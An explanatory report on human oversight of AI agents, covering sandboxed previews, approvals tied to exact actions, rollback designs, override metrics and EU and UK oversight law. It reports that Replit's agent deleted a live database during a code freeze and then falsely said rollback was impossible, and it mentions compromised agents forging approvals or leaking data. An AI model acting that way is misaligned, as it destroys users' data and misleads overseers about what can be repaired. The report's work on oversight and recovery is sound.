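Software can copy files much more easily than it can copy outside services. *ShellVis* (2026), a tool that previews scripts, keeps their file changes in a sandbox, but a script can also act outside it, for example by deleting an account on a remote server or printing a document. The paper suggests holding back such actions and letting the user type in the response she expects, so that the rest of the script can run. If she enters "account deleted" but the real server would have refused, the rest of the preview may be wrong.

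CAPER blocks outgoing network access during a preview. It reports where the command tried to connect and which files it had read beforehand, so the approver can see an attempted leak before any data leaves. But a harmless command that has to download something may fail in the preview. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a person always approve actions such as publishing software or using credentials, because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

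People may also not read the list of differences. If an agent changes 300 files in a session, a tired user may commit everything without noticing a deleted test folder in the middle of the list. Listing deletions and changes outside the project first would help, since 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied did harm outside the project. But a harmful edit to an ordinary project file would then be near the bottom. An organisation can test the order by seeding a harmful change at different points in the list and comparing how often people catch it.

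Even people who read the whole list can misjudge it, as Claude Code did in three of the YoloFS tests.

### Approving exactly what happens

A preview is useless if the system then does something else. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval applies to exactly the action the system carries out. If the agent writes the description on the approval screen, the person may approve a description that doesn't match the action.

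European payment rules already contain a version of this requirement. When someone confirms a remote payment with a code, the bank has to link that code to the amount and the recipient, and make sure the payer sees both. If either changes, the code is no longer valid.

Software can do the same for a file preview by computing a digital fingerprint of the changes, a short code that comes out different if any of the changes is altered. It stores the fingerprint with the user's approval and checks it against the changes just before applying them. If they don't match, it has to ask the user again. With the fingerprint in the approval log, an auditor can also check what the user agreed to as well as when.

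The real files may also change while the user is deciding. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's information about the software it operates may be hidden, delayed or out of date. Suppose a colleague corrects a settings file ten minutes after the preview began. If the user then commits the agent's version, she erases the correction, even though the system applies exactly what she approved. The software therefore has to check whether the files have changed since the preview began, and run the preview again if they have. On a busy system this could happen repeatedly, so the organisation may have to lock the files while she decides, and a slow decision then delays everyone else who needs them.

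## What can rollback repair, and what can it not?

Some mistakes become visible only after an action takes effect, even if the user studied the preview carefully. Rollback returns the system to its state before the action. This lengthens the intervention window, but only for effects that can still be reversed.

### Pausing, stopping and undoing

A user who sees an AI system going wrong may want to pause it, shut it down or undo what it has done. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates the difference between pausing and shutting down with the brake assistant in trucks. The assistant may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck. Some drivers therefore switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for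 a preset time, after which it resumes and signals to the driver that it is on again.

An emergency stop does not end automatically. Restarting can be slow and expensive, and Herrmann argues that this leads people to let a faulty process continue rather than stop it. His argument is conceptual, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of the kind he proposes, so there is little to test.

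Pausing or stopping an agent does not repair the damage it has already done. If Summer Yue had managed to stop her email agent from her phone after 20 deletions, she would have saved the rest of her inbox, but those 20 emails would still have been gone. A rollback could have restored them, but an agent that is still running might delete them again, so the user has to stop the agent before restoring the data.

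Herrmann also distinguishes temporary interventions from reconfiguration, which changes a system permanently. The senior triage nurse who lowers the threshold for level 2 is reconfiguring the tool. If she later restores the old threshold, it will apply to the next patient, but that won't reverse the decisions people made under the new one or the longer waits some patients had. The hospital would have to use the audit trail to find the affected patients who are still in the waiting room and reassess them.

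### What each kind of undo restores

Software can make an action reversible in several ways, and they restore different things:

| Mechanism | Email | Database change | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot: a copy of everything at one moment | Restores the user's mailbox, but can't recall a sent message | Restores every record, but erases later changes | Restores the payer's own books, but not the money |
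| Version history: earlier versions of each item | Restores an overwritten draft | Restores a single record | Shows the original payment details |
| Soft deletion: hiding an item and keeping it for a while | Restores a deleted message | Restores deleted records | Nothing to restore |
| Delayed sending: holding an action before it takes effect | Cancels the message | Discards the change | Cancels the transfer |
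| Compensating action: a new action that offsets the old one | Sends a correction | Writes the old values back | Refunds the money |

Of these, only delayed sending works fully in all three cases, because nothing has happened yet. However, it also delays every legitimate message and payment.

A compensating action, such as a correction or a refund, can leave some of the original harm in place. A correction doesn't make the recipient forget a confidential email, and a refund doesn't undo the fees a customer paid because her account was empty for a week. Compensating actions also depend on someone else's cooperation, and a fraudster won't send the money back. Restoring a snapshot to reverse a payment could make things worse, since the bank's books would then show money that has already left.

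### Undoing changes on someone else's server

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an undo function for AI agents when agents were much less capable. It argued that people should often judge the result of an agent's action instead of approving the action beforehand, because code is hard to understand before it runs. The paper accepted that this doesn't suit every task. With an audit report, for example, it may be better to check how the auditor reached the result.

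The GoEx system offered two ways to undo a database change. In one, the database holds the change as provisional until the user accepts or cancels it. This guarantees a clean undo, but other users may have to wait for that decision. In the other, the change takes effect immediately, and a language model writes a second command to reverse it. Nobody has to wait, but the reverse command may be wrong, so GoEx first tests both commands on a small mock database.

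Patil and colleagues limited the possible damage from actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. A user could let the agent read her email but not send any. Restricting permissions this way is still sensible, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

A more recent system, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, describe, avoids relying on a language model to write the reverse command. Planarian takes snapshots of the agent's own files and running programs. It also places an intermediary between the agent and an outside database, which handles each change as follows:

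1. It saves the old values of the records that the change will affect.
2. It makes the change and notes which records are new. The database carries out both of these steps as a single unit, so a crash can't leave a change without its undo information.
3. It adds the reverse action to a log.
4. If someone asks for a rollback, it applies the reverse actions, starting with the most recent, and then restores the agent's files and programs.

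Rollback has to apply the undo entries in the log from newest to oldest. Suppose an agent raises a price from 10 to 12 and then from 12 to 15. The log contains "set to 10" and "set to 12". Applying the newest entry first sets the price to 12 and then to 10, the original price. Applying the oldest first would leave it at 12.

Planarian refuses to run any request that it can't reverse. This protects the user well, but the prototype can reverse only database commands, so it offers no help with an email or a payment. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, because a rollback would overwrite their changes.

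In tests on 50 database tasks, saving the state after every request and then rolling back added about 3% to the total time. On nine system-administration tasks the extra time was about 1%, compared with 20% for a version that copied everything each time. With delays this small, organisations have little reason to avoid frequent snapshots. But the tests replayed recorded agent actions without users, so the results don't show whether a person would notice a mistake in time to ask for the rollback.

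### What a restored system can still get wrong

Most tools that restore an agent's working environment do not undo changes outside it. Guo and colleagues compared Planarian with nine earlier approaches. Four of the nine restore all of an agent's local files and programs, but none of those four reverses changes to outside services. Suppose an agent cleans up a customer database and writes a report of what it changed. Restoring only the agent's own files removes the report but leaves the database changes in place, so the user loses her best record of what went wrong.

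Even local snapshots don't restore everything. According to *Checkpoints*, the documentation for Sprites, a service that hosts such environments, a checkpoint covers the files a user has added or changed, but not the base image underneath or anything held only in memory, so a program halfway through a calculation would lose its progress. Rewinding a chat with an agent restores even less, because it returns the conversation to an earlier point but leaves the files as they are.

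After a rollback, the agent's memory may not match the restored system. An agent that remembers installing a program may try to use it even though the rollback removed it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) therefore separates facts about the abandoned attempt, which must be discarded, from lessons that remain useful. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its environment and keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts.

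A rollback can also leave traces that neither the user nor the agent can see. To save time, the server that runs a language model may store intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an audit in which stored calculations from an abandoned attempt changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained the discarded text. Rebuilding the calculations fixed every case. The problem probably affects only servers that keep a session's calculations after the user abandons an attempt, but on those servers an agent can behave differently after a rollback even when every file has been restored.

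A rollback can also cause a new mistake. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, and the user then restores a snapshot from before the payment because of an unrelated error. Neither the agent nor its files contain any record of the payment, so the agent pays again. A common protection gives each payment a unique reference that the payment service accepts only once. But as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an agent may write a slightly different request after a restore, and the service may treat it as new. A safer design keeps the record of outside actions separate from the snapshot and has the agent check with the payment service which payments have gone through before it tries again.

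### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people create software by describing it. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

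When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible. In a post on 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent had claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune also reports that he recovered the data, but describes the recovery as manual.

Lemkin could have learned this from Replit's own documentation. The Stack quotes the quick-start guide of the time, which listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Lemkin had the causal power to repair the damage, but for a while he did not know he had it. If he had believed the agent and started rebuilding the database by hand, a working rollback function would not have helped him. An interface should therefore take its list of recovery options from the backup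 system, because an agent that has just made a serious mistake is an unreliable source on whether the mistake can be repaired.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced a planning-only mode for the agent, improvements to rollback, and automatic separation of the development database from the production database, which customers use. This separation reduces the chance of another such deletion, but it also changes what a rollback covers. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, returning to a checkpoint now restores the project's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the production database. A user who loses production data has to use a separate function, which can restore that database to any second within a retention period.

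Restoring production data doesn't restore the application's code, so a user may need to roll back both. The restore also replaces all the live data, including any orders that customers placed after the mistake. If the user enters 9:00 as the restore point when the deletion happened at 15:00, she loses six hours of good data, and no later restore will recover it. It would help if she could inspect the old version before restoring it. Neon, a database supplier, describes how Replit can open an earlier version of an application in a temporary environment, with the code and data from the same moment.

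### Ten minutes instead of sixty seconds

Undo gives people more time, but they still have to notice that something is wrong. The bank's clerks notice 30% of wrong recommendations, and about 76% of their interventions arrive within the 60-second window, so they stop about 23% of wrong recommendations.

Suppose the bank makes an agreement with other banks that lets it recall any payment within ten minutes. The window is now 20 times the clerks' median latency of 30 seconds, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. With a log standard deviation of 1, the window ends 3.0 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve, and about 99.9% of interventions arrive in time:

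*errors stopped in time = 0.30 × 0.999 ≈ 0.30*

Almost no intervention is late any more, but about 70% of the errors remain uncorrected. Extending the window to two minutes would have produced two thirds of the improvement. Extending it further does very little for clerks who look at a payment once, decide it is fine and move on.

A longer window helps much more if new evidence arrives while it is open. The bank could notify customers of each payment as it leaves. If customers reported a fifth of the frauds that the clerks had missed within the ten minutes, the share of errors stopped would rise from 30% to 44%.

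People discover many mistakes only when they need what they have lost, so the rollback window has to be much longer than any reviewer's latency. Replit lets users choose a retention period between 6 hours and 7 days for their production database, or 28 days on its more expensive plans. Suppose users notice half of the losses they will ever notice within two days, and the times follow a log-normal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1.5. A 6-hour period would then cover about 8% of these losses, 7 days about 80% and 28 days about 96%. The detection times are invented, but an organisation could work out its own from past incidents.

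Keeping old versions for longer takes more storage, and a later rollback erases more work. Restoring a whole database to its state three weeks ago, for example, would erase three weeks of orders. It is usually better to open the old version beside the live one and copy back only the missing records.

### Rollback as a late override

Rolling back an agent's action is an override, because it reverses what the AI system did. Override rates miss rollbacks if they include only decisions made at the approval prompt. A change that a user approves at 10:00 and reverses at 11:00 would then count as accepted.

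An organisation can fill this gap with these measures:

- Rollback rate: the number of actions that people rolled back, divided by the number that took effect and could have been rolled back.
- Time to restore: the time from the person's request for a rollback until the restored system is working.
- Share of state restored: the share of what the action changed that returned to its earlier condition.

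Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions in a month. Its users refuse 40 of them at the prompt, an override rate of 2%. The other 1,960 take effect, and 1,500 of those are reversible. Users later roll back 30 of the reversible actions, which is also 2%. In total, users overrode 70 of the 2,000 actions, or 3.5%. A report based only on the prompts would leave out 43% of these overrides. The report should also state that 460 actions took effect and could not be reversed.

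A user's rollback counts as one override, however many actions it reverses. If she restores a checkpoint to get rid of one bad edit and loses 49 good ones, the log should record both the one override and the 50 reversed actions, because losing the good edits is a harm caused by the rollback. A rollback that an agent makes by itself, as Planarian allows, isn't an override, because no person decided to make it.

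Time to restore starts when intervention latency ends. If a reviewer notices a deletion after 20 minutes and the restore takes another 40, customers are without their data for an hour, and a faster reviewer could shorten that by at most a third.

The share of state restored needs a separate figure for each kind of effect, because a single percentage can mislead. Suppose an agent wrongly changes 400 customer records and emails 100 customers about the changes, and the rollback corrects 396 of the records. It has restored 99% of the records and none of the emails. Counting every item equally gives 79%, which is not the rate for either.

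Few developers publish such numbers. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback. None of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded, how much data it lost or what resources it required. Planarian's developers have since measured how much time rollback takes. *StateFork* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, gives developers a common way to measure the time and storage that several snapshot tools use, which should make comparison easier. An organisation can learn the rest from a drill, in which it damages a copy of its system on purpose, asks staff to restore it and compares the result with the original.

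### Does easy undo make people careless?

People may check an action less carefully before approving it if they know they can reverse a mistake. This is partly the purpose of undo. Patil and colleagues wanted to reduce the work of checking in advance, and a programmer would waste time studying every edit to a file that she can restore with one click.

Rollback may lead people to check less beforehand without checking more afterwards. At the bank, the ten-minute window would bring no benefit if the possibility of a recall made the clerks less careful and their catch rate fell from 30% to 23%.

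Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people review actions less carefully when they can undo them. The nearest evidence comes from Salerno and colleagues, whose participants said they look more closely at risky requests. Participants might treat reversible actions as less risky, but the study did not compare people who had an undo function with people who didn't.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show more clearly whether an action can be reversed. This seems right, but the label has to be correct. Replit's agent wrongly described a reversible deletion as permanent, and Lemkin still got his data back. Labeling a permanent deletion as reversible would be worse, since a user might approve it only because she thought she could undo it.

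A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question. Researchers could give a random half of reviewers an undo button, plant the same errors in everyone's work, and count how many errors each half caught before approval and how many remained a week later. If the group with the button caught fewer errors before approval but had fewer left after a week, the button would be worth the lost caution for reversible actions. The experiment should also include some irreversible actions, to test whether people who get used to undo become less careful where it isn't available.

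## What do laws and official guidance ask organisations to measure?

An organisation can choose most of these measures itself. But when an AI system helps decide who gets a job, a loan or urgent medical care, the law may require human oversight, and the organisation may have to show a regulator that this oversight is real. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the UK's data protection law sets a minimum override rate or a maximum latency.

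### Article 14 of the AI Act

Many of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text on human oversight as of 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the developer, must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" any output and stop the system in a safe state.

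A triage nurse could disregard a recommended level 3 by choosing a level without considering it. She could override it by entering level 2, or reverse it by accepting it and then moving the patient to a more urgent level an hour later. Many logs would capture only the override. If she disregarded the recommendation but chose level 3 anyway, the log would show an acceptance.

Article 14 is about what overseers can do, so a low override rate doesn't automatically breach it. But it also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A hospital whose nurses had a working override button but caught 10% of errors would struggle to claim that its oversight was effective. The law sets no minimum catch rate. Langer and colleagues report that a working group of lawyers and other researchers at the Dagstuhl seminar concluded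 that legal criteria alone can't determine whether oversight is effective, and that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement.

The one number in Article 14 is a minimum of two reviewers for matches from remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a public place. The reviewers must be competent and must verify each match separately before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each of two reviewers catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16%. The real share is probably higher, because a blurry photo that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead the other.

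### Logs, staff and dates

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, it lists minimum contents, including when each use started and ended and who verified the match. For other high-risk systems, it requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't list overrides or response times. An organisation could therefore comply with Article 12 without logging enough to compute its intervention latency.

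Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is long enough to learn whether a triage patient needed intensive care, but a bank may not know for years whether a borrower will repay, so a bank that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to check its overrides against outcomes.

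Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), offers more practical advice in a non-binding guide. It recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action finally taken, which would be enough to compute an override rate. It also suggests testing overseers with deliberate errors, but only outside live use, and it sets no pass mark. In its example, the system proposes a wrong insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the mistake and enter the right dose.

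Even a complete record of overrides may not show that they came in time. One user on Futurium, a forum hosted by the European Commission, argued in a comment on the discussion *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* that most tools can show that somebody pressed override, but far fewer can show that the action was still reversible at that moment. An auditor needs both facts, so the log should also record when the intervention window closed.

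Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps. AESIA reports that prEN 18229-1, the European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, was still in development in December 2025.

An amending law has given organisations more time to prepare by moving the original Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date covers a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage, so it would probably apply to a European version of the triage tool. The later date covers AI in products that already need safety approval.

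### Routine agreement in UK law

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention. An employer can become subject to these duties without changing its software if its reviewers stop paying attention. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, writes that the rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are more permissive than the general prohibition they replaced.

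The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system's outputs and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed them. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* quoted this warning as early as 2019, and the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* repeats it.

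Because this test has two parts, a reviewer who overrides 1% of recommendations can pass if she can show what she examined. The ICO suggests she consider information beyond the data the AI used, for example by speaking to the person concerned. It also wants reviewers to be able to explain why they accepted recommendations, as well as why they rejected them.

That guidance predates the 2025 Act. Under the ICO's newer draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a human reviewer should review the decision while she can still affect the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. She has to do this for every decision. If a bank reviews only a tenth of its automated loan refusals, the other nine tenths are solely automated, regardless of how many refusals the reviewers override.

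The draft chapter asks organisations to record how the human was involved. It sets no override rate and doesn't repeat the warning about routine agreement, but it still requires the involvement to be more than "a token gesture". The ICO's (2026) consultation on the draft closed on 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

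The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers the regulator examined thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making the decisions alone. For organisations that want to check their own oversight, the ICO's *Human review* recommends logging every override with its reasons and giving reviewers manageable caseloads. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to test them.

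### International guidance and AI agents

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on controllability, covers how control passes between an AI system and a person, the resources this takes, and how to handle uncertainty during the transfer. Because it is a general framework for many kinds of system, it can't set a time limit for a particular transfer.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is voluntary. It calls for safety metrics that reflect response times for AI system failures, clear responsibility for deactivating a system that misbehaves, and monitoring plans that include override and recovery. It doesn't specify whether response time starts with the failure or with the alert. In OpenAI's July incident, the response time was 11.7 days measured from the failure and less than six hours measured from the alert.

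Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks that the oversight still works. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO similarly expects approval thresholds proportionate to what an agent can do with personal data. Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, says the ICO's own guidance on agents is due in spring 2027.

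### A minimum override rate

Regulators set no number, so an organisation might set its own minimum override rate. This can look like an easy safeguard against rubber-stamping after cases like the Polish job centres, where clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the software's results.

Suppose a hospital requires nurses to override at least 5% of yes-or-no recommendations from a tool that is wrong in 2% of cases. In every 1,000 recommendations, nurses who catch all 20 errors must still reverse 30 correct recommendations to meet the target. That leaves 30 wrong decisions, compared with 20 if the tool had decided alone.

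A real nurse short of her quota would probably look for changes that make little difference, such as moving a patient from level 4 to level 5 when the waiting room is empty. This would do less harm than the calculation suggests, but the hospital could no longer learn anything about her attention from the override rate.

A maximum override rate can be more dangerous. If an update broke the tool and its error rate jumped to 15%, nurses who kept to a 10% limit would have to let at least 50 errors through in every 1,000 cases. The hospital would also lose an early sign of the fault, because the override rate could not rise past the limit. Time targets have similar problems, since reviewers can meet a 30-second minimum by leaving the case open while they do something else.

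### Counting disengagements in California

California's experience with automated cars shows that a count of interventions can change even when the cars stay the same. For years, the state required companies testing these cars on public roads to report how often they disengaged the automation because the technology failed or because the test driver needed to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

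The total counted both overrides, in which a driver takes control from the car, and handovers, in which the software detects a fault and gives up control without anyone having rejected its decision.

Companies also had to judge whether safety had required a takeover. In its report for 2018, Apple counted a disengagement about every 1.1 miles. From July of that year, it focused on "important disengagements", which might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a breach of traffic rules, and these occurred about once every 2,000 miles. Apple's cars may have improved during the year, but the narrower definition surely explains much of the roughly 1,800-fold difference.

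The choice of route can have a large effect too. Suppose a company's cars disengage once every 500 miles in the city and once every 10,000 miles on the motorway. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it reports 105 disengagements, or one every 952 miles. If it drives the same total but only 10,000 miles in the city, it reports 29, or one every 3,448 miles. The reported distance between disengagements more than triples with the same software.

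A ranking also gives companies a reason to tell test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the tests more dangerous. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving car company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that disengagements don't show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Cruise's figures were among the best, so he had little to gain from discrediting the measure.

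Similar problems would arise if hospitals had to publish their override rates, because a hospital could change its rate by redefining an override or by using the tool for easier patients. Disengagement and override records can still help engineers who examine the individual events.

### Alarms and how people respond to them

A hospital can investigate when its override rate is unusual, instead of setting a target for the rate. The ICO recommends something similar for risk in general. It says an organisation should quickly assess outcomes that go beyond its target levels and act if necessary, perhaps by temporarily increasing human scrutiny.

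Suppose nurses with similar patients override 6% of recommendations on average, and each nurse handles 200 a month. The hospital investigates anyone with four or fewer overrides in a month. A nurse whose long-run rate is 6% has about a 0.6% chance of being investigated in a given month, so a department with 40 such nurses would have about three unwarranted investigations a year. A nurse whose long-run rate is 1% would be investigated in about 95% of months.

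The alarm needs enough cases to work. A nurse who handles only 20 recommendations a month and has a long-run override rate of 6% still has a 29% chance of making no overrides in a given month, so the hospital should combine several months of data before drawing conclusions about her.

An investigator would then review a sample of the recommendations the nurse accepted. The sample may show that she had easy patients, that she had too many patients to check properly, or that she missed obvious errors. A fixed target would treat all three situations alike. The hospital should also investigate unusually high override rates, which may mean that the tool has got worse.

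However, people can treat any alarm threshold as a target. Once nurses know that five overrides will prevent an investigation, a nurse who normally makes two can add three pointless ones. Managers may raise or lower the threshold to avoid paperwork. UK organisations also have a reason to want some overrides on record, because routinely agreeing with the AI could bring their decisions under the rules for automated decisions.

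Keeping the threshold secret would help for a while, but nurses would probably work it out eventually, and they could fairly object to secret rules about their work. It seems better to give them less reason to avoid an investigation, by looking at the workload and the tool before blaming anyone. The ICO already insists that reviewers be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system, and nurses who agree with the system after a proper check need the same confidence.

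The hospital should also reread random cases from nurses who haven't set off the alarm. A nurse could get above the threshold by making three pointless overrides, but rereading her cases could still reveal errors in the recommendations she accepted.
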